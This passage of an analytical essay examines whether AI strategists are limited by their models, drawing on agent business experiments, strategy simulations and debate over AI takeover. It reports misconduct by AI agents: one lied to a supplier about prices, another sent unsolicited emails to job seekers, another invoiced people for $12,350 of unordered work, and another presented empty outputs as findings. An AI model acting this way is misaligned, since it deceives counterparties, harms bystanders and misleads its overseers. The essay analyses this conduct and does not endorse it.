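Most investors couldn't have read the study during the middle period, so the fall to 74 is probably due mainly to the optimizer's curse: academics had reported the patterns that looked best, and these looked good partly by luck. The further fall of 32 points is McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of investors trading on what they had read. Returns fell more for the patterns that had looked most profitable, and less among shares that were risky or expensive to trade.

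This partly supports premise 5 of the specification thesis, that a model expires because others react to it. Two-fifths of the original return remained after publication, even though the market was full of professionals looking for such opportunities. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later studied 39 national stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Outside finance, a planner might benefit from a good model for years before rivals copied or countered it.

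### Keeping the plan secret

An investor who found one of these patterns first and told nobody could have kept more of the return. Grunberg and Modigliani's private predictions work the same way, because people can't react to a forecast they haven't heard. An AI could make millions of private forecasts about its rivals without changing their behavior, so reflexivity is not an obstacle to planning as such.

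Secrecy protects a forecast only until the planner acts on it. Suppose an investor privately expects a share to rise by 1%, and each £1 million of buying raises the price of the whole order by 0.1%. An order of £5 million earns 0.5%, or £25,000. An order of £10 million earns nothing, even though nobody else has seen the forecast. Secrecy therefore works best for a planner whose actions are small compared with the market, or one that can finish before others respond. The appliance firm could keep its plans quiet until launch day, apart from what its distributor and new landlord let slip. But it would earn most of its profit in the years afterwards, when the market leader could see what it was doing.

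A forecaster's size also affects how much its forecasts change what they describe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for how much a company can shift people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. A traffic service with millions of users has far more of it than a new competitor. A strategist that became as influential as the largest companies would no longer be too small to affect what it forecasts.

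A secret plan can't serve as a promise or a threat. A firm that intends to match any price cut may deter rivals from cutting prices by saying so. While the plan stays secret, the planner also gets no evidence about how people would react if they found out.

### Steering by the reaction

A planner can instead include the reaction in its model. If the reaction at the first bridge is known to be linear, two forecasts are enough to work it out. A forecast of 0 produced 60 cars and a forecast of 60 produced 30. The line through those points gives 40 cars for a forecast of 40, so the third forecast can be exactly right. This is an answer to premise 5, because a reaction included in the model no longer makes the model wrong.

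The planner has to separate the effect of its forecasts from everything else. If the app always forecasts light traffic when it rains, the planner can't tell whether the rain or the forecast changed the number of cars. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the planner must record its forecasts and should vary some of them for reasons unrelated to the situation. Randomly raising or lowering the forecast by five cars on some days would be enough. A company could do the same by announcing different plans at random, but that would be expensive.

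The effect of a forecast on the outcome it predicts may be hard to detect, even with good records. A 2023 study led by Perdomo used almost a decade of data on a system that warns Wisconsin schools which pupils are likely to drop out. If the warnings led to useful help, they should have prevented some of the dropouts they predicted. The study found that the system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but couldn't rule out that the system had no effect.

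Assuming a form for the reaction, such as a straight line, greatly reduces the data needed to estimate it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a comparison of the two approaches by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic. With five settings to adjust, a method that assumes almost nothing about the reaction may need about 64 times as much data to halve its error. A method that assumes a particular form needs about four times as much to halve its sampling error, but more data cannot remove the error from assuming the wrong form. This illustrates the specification thesis, although a rough form may still be the better choice when data are scarce.

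Trial runs can mislead too. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn from a sample, such as an app's existing users, and make forecasts about a wider population. In the worst case, the sample reacts to the forecasts in ways that make them come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false. If the appliance firm tells shops in a trial town that its new kettle will be popular, they might give it the best shelf and sell many. Nationally, the same forecast might lead the market leader to bring out a cheaper kettle, so that the firm's sells poorly. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because a planner that steers people strongly learns less about what they would otherwise have done.

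Using a forecast to bring about a chosen result is harder than making a forecast that comes true. Suppose the city wants 50 cars a minute on the first bridge. According to the formula, the app should publish 20. That works until drivers notice that 50 cars come when the app publishes 20. If they then treat a published 20 as 50, only 35 cars come. People in the Lucas critique similarly adjust to a new policy once they understand it. Only a forecast of 40 gives drivers no reason to stop believing the app. The city would do better to change the toll, which affects drivers whether or not they trust the app.

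## How AI agents do in simulations and in the real world

Simulated customers react only in ways their simulation allows, while real people can change how they respond, as when drivers stop believing a traffic app. If the specification thesis is right, an AI agent that runs a business well in a simulation should do worse with real customers, whose behaviour nobody has written down. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has had agents run businesses both in simulations and with real customers.

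### One vending machine for a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which an agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make as much money as it can. The agent looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, among other things. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The goal is completely clear, because only the final bank balance counts.

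As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with $15,515 on average, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $7,524 for GPT-5.5. The best agents kept working at the same rate all year and got low prices from suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of computing for a year at $810 for Astra and $104 for the smaller GPT-6 Sol, so both would still have made money after that expense.

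In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut each other or make deals. Andon Labs ran four games between three agents that it had also tested alone.

| Agent | Final balance alone | Final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

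Adaptive competitors therefore reduced profits but came nowhere near eliminating them. Some of the drop would probably have happened without adaptation, because three machines in one place have to share customers.

Some of the simulated profits may depend on suppliers who are unusually easy to fool. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice. Lying doesn't explain the top score, however, because Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which earned it, never lied.

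Agents have also run real vending machines, which is the closest comparison. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay people to restock the machines. Customers could write to the agents to request new products, which gave them far more ways to influence the business than an ordinary vending machine would. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls another AI-run machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the AI to give away everything it had. Most customers wouldn't try to break the machine as the reporters did, but a business open to the public has to survive the few who would.

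### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026 Andon Labs published a much more open-ended test, in which the agents had to think of a business as well as run it. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three language models each started five businesses on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

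All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The range in the last column comes from the results for each business.

| Agent | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business | Best and worst business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 | −$18, −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 | −$95, −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 | −$130, −$311 |

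GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It put only $65 per business into advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. This was correct under the scoring used, since a business that never opened would have beaten all 15, though it would also have learned very little about its customers. Andon Labs attributed Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report.

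Claude Fable 5.2 came second but was the only agent that attracted a small but steady flow of buyers. One of its businesses brought in $316 from four sales of energy-code reports, which builders need for permits. Another brought in $338 from two sales of same-day funeral programmes but still lost $503. Fable's five businesses together spent about $1,711 and got back 41 cents of each dollar, compared with 9 cents for Gemini's.

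The only human comparison is for advertising. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7% means about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have produced 26 sales and, at Fable's average price of $63, about $1,640 in revenue. That is slightly less than Fable spent, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. So an agent that matched people at turning clicks into sales would probably also have lost a little money, unless it had advertised more cheaply or chosen a better product.

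### What the losses can't settle

The simulation and the real-world test differ in much more than whether the customers were real, so the contrast between $15,515 in the first and a loss in the second doesn't by itself show that the agents' ability fails to carry over.

The most important difference is time. A vending agent has a year to recover from early mistakes, while the businesses had just over three days. Few companies started by people would be profitable that soon, and nobody tested people with the same $1,000 and rules. The deadline also turns useful spending into a loss. A shop that spends $300 finding out which advertisement works can use the answer for years, but here the agent's result included the whole $300 cost and almost none of the benefit.

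An agent also couldn't learn much from three days of clicks. If 1.7% of visitors bought from one web page and 4% from another, an agent would need about 820 visitors to each page to detect the difference reliably, by the formula used earlier for acquisitions. Fable's businesses averaged about 130 clicks each. A better reasoner might have guessed which page would sell more, but no agent could have established it from the results.

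The tasks differ as well. The vending agent starts with a machine, a location and a stream of passing customers, so some of the strategic choices have already been made. In the real test, the agents had to find a product that people wanted and then get people to look at it. Most of the businesses failed at one of these steps. Under the specification thesis, these steps would be the missing part of the model, since nobody had given the agents a list of possible businesses or the demand for each.

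GPT-6 Astra set the vending record, but a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ran the real businesses. Five businesses per agent is also a small sample, and the weeks before Christmas are an unusual time to open a shop. However, the published losses leave out the cost of computing, so the actual losses were larger. According to Faisal, Andon Labs concluded that the best agents can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The results are consistent with that, but the test was too short to show how close the agents are.

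### Agents that hardly met a customer

Another company's experiment suggests that removing the rule against contacting strangers might not have helped, though the rule looks like a serious handicap for a new business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and had no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself.

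One Grok 4.5 agent collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from a forum and offered to rewrite their CVs. Several recipients told it to stop, and one started a public discussion to complain. A Qwen 3.8 agent hit limits on its email and began invoicing people who had ordered nothing. It billed them $12,350 before the company stopped it and cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the 72 hours.

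This is weaker evidence than Andon Labs' test. The agents had less money, most ran on older or less capable language models, and the company had to halt two of them. More importantly, only 11 genuine visitors reached any of their websites, so the experiment shows that the agents were bad at attracting attention but hardly tests whether they could have understood customers.

An earlier trial shows more clearly how access affects an agent's results. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. The agent wrote good code and correctly decided that the app needed users more than features. But bot detectors kept it off the forums where it wanted to promote the app, faulty logins kept it from buying advertisements, and its virtual payment card didn't work. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the app earned no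 new revenue.

In the last 12 hours the agent changed the app's price six times. The app had only five new users in a day, so the agent couldn't tell whether any price was better than the last. But a person whom every website treated as a robot would also have struggled, so this failure is as much evidence of how websites treat agents as of how well agents plan.

### A battery company with an ageing product

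Business schools have long used simulations to teach strategy, which put agents in a position closer to a chief executive's. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 language models on one called Back Bay Battery. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, an established battery earns about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, earns about 20%. Each year the player enters 14 numbers covering sales forecasts, prices and research spending for both products.

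Around the fourth year, foreign competition reduces sales of the old battery. Supercapacitor sales can grow quickly, but only if the company has spent several years improving the features customers care about. Players who ignore the supercapacitor usually make good profits in a shrinking company, while those who invest heavily in it too early run out of money. The simulation fires players for repeated losses or badly wrong forecasts.

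Allen and McDonald gave each run a score from 0 to 1 based equally on total profit, total revenue and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. They changed the names of the company and its products and rewrote the introduction so that the language models wouldn't recognise the exercise and recall the published solution. They compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

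The language models improved until early 2025, when o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat the students' average. Later, generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell below it. They made high profits but spent little or nothing on the supercapacitor. In one run, GPT-5 explained that the research would take too long to pay off.

Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on the goal, which the instructions left open. A company that wants profit within eight years might be happy with GPT-5's results. Allen and McDonald tested this by telling the language models to concentrate on the new technology. GPT-5 did slightly better but still trailed the best results under the original instructions. o3-mini did much worse with the added instruction, because it spent heavily on the supercapacitor and was fired. So the unstated goal explains some of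 the poor results, but these agents were also bad at balancing two goals once they had them.

The students may have had a hint, since they were taking a course about disruptive technologies. The newest language models in the test date from late 2025, so it doesn't measure how current ones would do. The simulation always responds to the same decisions in the same way, and no rival in it plans against the player, so a search program that could replay it thousands of times would probably find an excellent strategy. But the agents struggled when they had only one attempt and the consequences of a research decision took years to appear.

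### Forecasts, office work and a network

Forecasting tests what an agent knows about the world without requiring it to find customers or spend money. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting real events. It scored both by average squared error, adjusted for question difficulty. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 before adjustment. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute's trend line projected that language models would catch up around the end of 2026, so they may well have done so by now. Even then, a forecaster only has to estimate the chance of an event that somebody else has described, while the appliance firm first has to realise that its distributor might be for sale.

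The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work. Its first full round used 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, and that every result would have needed revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six language models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees either.

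The agents did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the language models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty responses as a discovery about the models. Correct calculations would not have prevented this error, because GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted what its experiment measured.

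Over six months, the best language models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart reported this alongside the disappointing result on office work.

AI agents have also succeeded outside games. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's latest models had taken control of a simulated company network. Nobody had scripted a route through it or planted a weakness, so the agents had to work out much of how the network operated for themselves. But computers usually respond to an attempt within seconds, and there were no active defenders who could have noticed a failed attempt and closed the route the agents were using.

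### What separates the successes from the failures

Three explanations fit some of this evidence. Agents may succeed when they get quick, checkable feedback, when they can try things repeatedly, or when nobody reacts to what they do. The table's entries are rough judgements.

| Task | Quick, checkable feedback | Repeatable trials | Others react | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | yes | yes | only programmed enemies | over 90% wins |
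| Company network | yes | yes | no active defenders | success |
| Vending machine, alone | yes | yes | simulated customers and suppliers | large profit |
| Vending machine, Arena | yes | yes | rival agents too | smaller profit |
| Battery company | partly, with long delays | no | no rival players | mixed |
| Epoch's own work | often no | few | no | below standard |
| Real businesses | clicks yes, sales few | few | yes | losses |

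The easiest explanation to test is the absence of people who react to the agents. Agents made money in the Arena against rivals who reacted to them, and the strongest language models broke even against equilibrium play in GENSTRAT's betting games. Yet agents fell short at Epoch, where nobody was trying to outwit them. Reacting people are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agents to fail. They could still be the main problem in a real market, where customers and rivals have many more options than the Arena allows, as the reporters showed with the vending machine.

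Feedback fits the results better. Every clear success in the table came with a quick and fairly definite sign of whether an action had worked, and so did the games of ARC-AGI-3, where agents start without the rules or the goal. But the same tasks also allowed repeated trials. Environments that respond in seconds usually allow more attempts than those that take years, so these results can't show whether fast, clear feedback or repeated trials matter more. Andon Labs could separate the two by delaying the vending agents' sales reports by three months and changing nothing else. The agents could then try as many prices as before but would find out much later how well each had worked.

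The data also don't show whether the agents misunderstood the market or had poor access to it. If bot detectors keep an agent off a forum, its plan may fail even if it understands the forum's members well. There may also have been no plan that would have earned a profit in 77 hours under Andon Labs' rules. In that case, the best possible result was zero, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of it by only $89 per business.

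None of these experiments separately varied the quality of the agents' information and the amount of computing they used, as the imagined manufacturer did in its forty towns. Andon Labs could run the same comparison with real businesses over a full year, using sales records from similar shops as the better information. People could run ten more businesses with the same money and rules.

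## Whether a superhuman strategist would be limited by its model

Tests of today's agents can't settle how good a superhuman strategist would be, and arguments about one often mix up three claims:

- An AI strategist would make mistakes.
- It would be little better than the best human strategists.
- It would be little better than human strategists who have AI tools.

The specification thesis is a good reason to expect mistakes, since a planner with an incomplete model will sometimes be surprised. But a strategist can make many mistakes and still have a large advantage. For example, a casino loses almost half of all bets on red at roulette, but it makes money because it wins slightly more than half.

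The other two claims compare an AI with people, either with or without tools. If an AI were little better than people without tools, it would also be little better than people who had them, unless the tools made people worse. The reverse doesn't follow, because people might need the tools to keep up. The claim about people with tools is therefore easier to defend. It is also more relevant in practice, because an AI strategist's rivals would probably have AI too.

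### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman defend the claim about people with tools. They wrote it to dispute the idea that an AI with its own long-term goals would end up in control of humanity.

They imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, and they assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI that can plan over years. They still doubt that the all-AI firm would have much advantage.

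Their reason is that intelligence helps less as the horizon lengthens. Sophisticated weather models do far better than simple ones at forecasting a few days ahead, but little better than the seasonal average at forecasting months ahead. If companies and countries are like the weather in this way, an AI engineer would have a larger advantage over a human engineer than an AI chief executive would have over a human one.

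In real life, a company also can't return to last year and try a different strategy, the way AlphaZero could return to a chess position and try a different move. This makes it hard to train an AI on long tasks, because few attempts get far enough for the AI to learn anything. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps.

A human chief executive could still benefit from an AI's advice when the AI can explain it, for instance by saying that selling at a loss will win market share. An AI chief executive would therefore have an advantage only with strategies too complicated to explain, like a chess sacrifice that works because of a huge number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think such strategies are much less useful outside games, where nobody can predict the replies.

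One reader commented under the essay that an AI needs to find only one winning strategy beyond human understanding, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. That is a fair objection to the confident title, but the AI would also have to recognise which of its strategies would win.

Another reader raised a stronger objection, that scientists also plan for the long term. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, about 20 years before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof as they go, which suggests that the length of a plan matters less than whether the planner can check its progress.

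### Known rules, unpredictable results

The essay's main argument is about unpredictability, which can exist even with a perfect model. For example, a system might start with a number between 0 and 1 and, at each step, double it and drop any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Anyone who knows this rule has a perfect model of the system. But if they can measure the starting number only to within 0.001, the error doubles at every step, and after ten steps the forecast is worthless. Measuring a million times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only 20 steps.

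In a system like this, neither learning more about the rules nor searching more would help. Barak and Edelman are therefore more pessimistic about long-range strategy than the specification thesis requires, since it allows a planner with a better model to gain a lot. But their argument applies only beyond the point where forecasts stop being useful, and they don't estimate where that point is for a company. A firm that could forecast three years ahead would have a large advantage over rivals who could forecast only two, even if nobody could forecast ten.

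### Swedish executives' test scores

To support their claim about executives, Barak and Edelman use a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues of the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. The average man scores 5. These are some of the results:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
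| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The essay argues that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Companies might be hiring the wrong people, but the essay considers this implausible given how much they pay chief executives.

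The scale stops at 9, only two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could have averaged three standard deviations above it. But 6.7 is well below 9, so companies don't hire only the highest scorers.

A more serious problem is that companies select for many qualities at once. Suppose an executive's performance depends equally on 16 unrelated qualities, including the cognitive ability the test measures, and companies hire the best 0.1% of people overall. Those people would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in overall performance, but only 3.37/√16 = 0.84 in each quality. That is almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large companies, even though cognitive ability matters as much as each of the other qualities in this example. Raising cognitive ability by four standard deviations would raise overall performance by one standard deviation.

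An AI might have far more of this ability than any person. We don't know whether the benefit would keep growing at the same rate, and no data on people can settle the question.

Doctors' high scores also partly reflect selection rather than what the work requires, because medical schools admit students largely on grades and test results. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size. Ability may matter more in large companies, or large companies may just get the first choice of candidates. To find out how much ability helps, researchers would have to compare the performance of similar companies whose executives had different scores.

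### Building a better model

The most direct reply to the specification thesis is that building a model is itself a cognitive task, and AI may become better at it than people. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar video games in fewer actions than most human testers. Some evidence also comes from business.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested language models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers and asked three investors with MBAs to rank all the projects.

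They then compared each predicted ranking with the actual ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The human forecasters' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Several language models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster.

Several models did better than every human forecaster, though Gemini's lead is somewhat inflated because it was the best of many models on only 30 projects. This is good evidence against the claim that AI would be little better than people, at least for forecasts of this kind. Combining human and AI judgements also did no better than the best model alone, so the people added little. Similarly, in chess, teams of people and programs used to beat programs playing alone, but Barak and Edelman themselves suspect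 that the human partner is now unnecessary.

A chief executive who always followed the AI's advice would do as well as the AI, so the claim about people with tools would still be true, even though the AI would be the actual strategist.

The best objection to this reply is that data arrive slowly. The forecasters had a description of each project and needed to predict only the outcome of a single fundraising campaign. A company deciding what to sell in five years has no such descriptions, and even a better reasoner has to wait for the results of its first attempt.

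### Rivals who are just as ignorant

An AI strategist doesn't need an accurate model if its rivals' models are worse. Suppose the appliance firm and the market leader each estimate how many kettles the country will buy, and whoever is closer wins a contract. Their errors are independent, with standard deviations of *a* for the firm and *b* for the leader. The firm's chance of winning is

(2/π) × arctan(*b*/*a*).

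If *a* is 10,000 kettles and *b* is 12,000, the firm wins 56% of the time. That rate stays the same if both errors are ten times larger, because it depends only on their ratio.

This reply is much weaker when sales also depend on something neither firm can predict. Suppose a recession or a new fashion shifts sales by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50,000. The firm's chance of winning then falls to 51%. Its estimate is still better than the leader's, but luck now decides most contests. This is Barak and Edelman's argument in another form, since shared ignorance about the future reduces the better forecaster's advantage.

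A strategist can be better than its rival and still fail. If hardly anyone in a country wants an electric kettle, two competing firms that invest in kettles can both lose their money, and the one that made the smaller mistake may still go bankrupt.

### Looking again and taking control

A strategist can also make up for a poor forecast by replanning often. In the doubling example, someone who measures the number again every five steps never has an error above 0.032, even though a forecast ten steps ahead is worthless. Likewise, a firm that reviews its prices every month doesn't need to know next year's demand.

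This works only if new information arrives while the firm can still change course, so it helps much less with building a new factory than with setting prices.

Another option is to control events that are hard to predict. Gwern quotes a summary of John von Neumann's view that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm would fall, but a person can keep it upright with small movements because a small push has a large effect. An AI strategist might similarly stop a price war with a single early phone call, even if it could never have predicted how the price war would unfold.

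This kind of balancing requires quick feedback and no opposition. Von Neumann was talking about the weather, and some 75 years later meteorologists can predict it far better but can't control it. In business, rivals also resist. A firm that tries to control its market by buying up distributors may provoke a regulator or drive its competitors into an alliance.

### What a 52% chance is worth

Gwern also argues that small advantages compound. Chess ratings from 2016 suggested that the best program would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. This would give it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

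A strategist's advantage over its rivals may be much smaller. Suppose it has a 52% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests with equal stakes. It then has a 62% chance of winning more contests than it loses, a 7% chance of finishing level and a 31% chance of finishing behind. After 1,000 contests, its chance of being ahead is 89%. If it had a 60% chance of winning each contest, its chance of being ahead after 100 would be about 97%.

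A company that makes two acquisitions a year would need 50 years to reach 100 contests. An AI that ran hundreds of companies could reach that number much sooner, which is an advantage over a human executive. But if the companies all used the same model, they might share its mistakes, so their contests would not be independent, and in the extreme case they would all win or all lose.

The strategist also has to know how large its advantage is. If it stakes a fixed share of its capital on each contest, the share that gives the fastest long-run growth is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is its chance of winning. For 52% that is 4%, and after 52 wins and 48 losses its capital has grown by a factor of

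1.04^52 × 0.96^48 = 1.083.

Now suppose the strategist wrongly believes that its chance is 55%. It stakes 10% each time, and the same results leave it with

1.10^52 × 0.90^48 = 0.904

of its original capital. An error of three percentage points has turned a gain of 8% into a loss of almost 10%. A hundred results would not reliably reveal the error, because luck alone typically changes the number of wins by about five. Compounding therefore depends on having a good model of one's own abilities.

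Rivals can also copy whatever works. If copying halves the strategist's advantage after every ten contests, the strategist can expect to be less than one win ahead after 100, instead of the four it could expect if its advantage stayed constant.

Small advantages are more valuable when moves are irreversible. If each major move has a 2% chance of ruining a company, the company has a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them. A strategist that cut the risk to 1% would raise this to 61%. But learning how to cut the risk is hard, because few companies survive the mistakes they would need to learn from.

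### A strategist that nobody follows

Most arguments about model and search assume that an organisation will carry out whatever plan the strategist chooses. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, examines what happens when managers can ignore that plan. He builds on Eric Van den Steen's theory that a strategy is the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others.

Suppose a strategist is right with probability *s* and a manager acting alone is right with probability *m*. If the strategist can only advise, and the manager follows the advice with probability *r*, the decision is right with probability

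*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

The table applies this formula to two of Gans's invented examples. The managers would be right on their own 80% of the time in the first example and 60% in the second.

| Decision | Strategist | Right if it gives orders | Managers follow its advice | Right if it only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a supply chain | AI | 90% | 85% | 88.5% |
| Improving a supply chain | human | 75% | 70% | 76.5% |
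| Entering a new market | AI | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Entering a new market | human | 80% | 80% | 76% |

Gans expects AI to need formal authority least where its analysis is strongest. With plenty of data, the AI can show that it is right, so it hardly needs the power to give orders. In a new market, it has less evidence to offer, and managers mostly ignore it.

He also suggests that an AI could be better at making commitments. If an AI announces that it will build more factories, rivals may believe it because a program is less likely than a person to abandon its rules. But he expects human strategists to be better at avoiding price competition by inventing distinctive products.

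Gans assumes these strengths without testing them. He admits that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people draws on familiar stereotypes. The Kickstarter results count against that contrast, since the language models were judging new products from written descriptions. But his point about managers doesn't depend on the stereotypes, because an AI with an excellent model could still achieve little if nobody acted on its advice.

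### The dispute among strategy researchers

In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short essays from a conference debate, Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy if researchers make it verifiable. A chess program learns from wins and losses, and Csaszar wants equivalent tests for strategy, such as predicting how a product launch will turn out. AI could then generate and score millions of combinations of business models and markets. Even a rough scoring method might find good strategies that people would miss, though the optimizer's curse would also push the most overrated ones to the top.

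Teppo Felin argues that success at well-specified optimization doesn't carry over to strategy, because AI learns from the past and strategy requires new theories about the future. He imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was on trial for arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Felin says the model's answer would be that Galileo was wrong. But many scholars at the time also said he was wrong, and most of them had never made the observations that Galileo made with a telescope. The example is better evidence that new observations are needed than that machines can't reason about them.

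Felin's evidence from venture capital is stronger. He cites a 2025 study by Bonelli that found investors who adopted AI tools chose more start-ups that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, huge successes. However, the study covered machine-learning tools and predictive analytics, which can't reason about a new idea the way current language models can.

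*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models. They learn to continue text, and training favours common patterns over rare ones, so McBride concludes that they cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. That conclusion is no longer tenable for science, because language models have since solved open problems in mathematics. It could still be partly right about strategy, where nobody can check a new idea as quickly as a proof.

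Karim Lakhani, another contributor to the debate, argues that critics should compare AI with real experts rather than perfect reasoners. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. But he also reports an experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within its abilities and 20% worse on tasks beyond them. AI tools can therefore make people perform worse, and the claim that people with these tools would keep up with an AI strategist holds only if they know when to trust the tools.

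Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, come closest to the specification thesis. In their mathematical model, every firm in a market lets an AI choose its business model from a list that may contain trillions. Each AI sees only the results of the business models it uses. Suppose an AI correctly estimates that leasing kettles to hotels earns 10 million a year, but estimates that selling them in shops would earn 8 million when the true figure is 15 million. If it judges a trial too expensive, it will go on leasing. Its forecasts for leasing will be almost perfect, so its results will not reveal the mistake.

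Neshenko and Ryall prove that their AI firms eventually settle into this kind of pattern, in which forecasts are accurate for whatever the firms do but better options may remain untried. A manager could restart the search by adding a new business model to the list, but would have little reason to do so while profits were high. The proof doesn't establish that people would do better, because Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can add to the list and the AI can't. They also note that human organisations get stuck in the same way.

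The introduction to the special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, distinguishes what an AI can do from what a company will let it do. It ranks strategic tasks from forecasting trends up to inventing a new kind of business, and predicts that companies will hand over the tasks whose results they can measure, regardless of how much reasoning those tasks require. If so, an AI might set prices across a company for years before any board let it choose an acquisition, and it would have hardly any data on acquisitions despite having plenty on prices.
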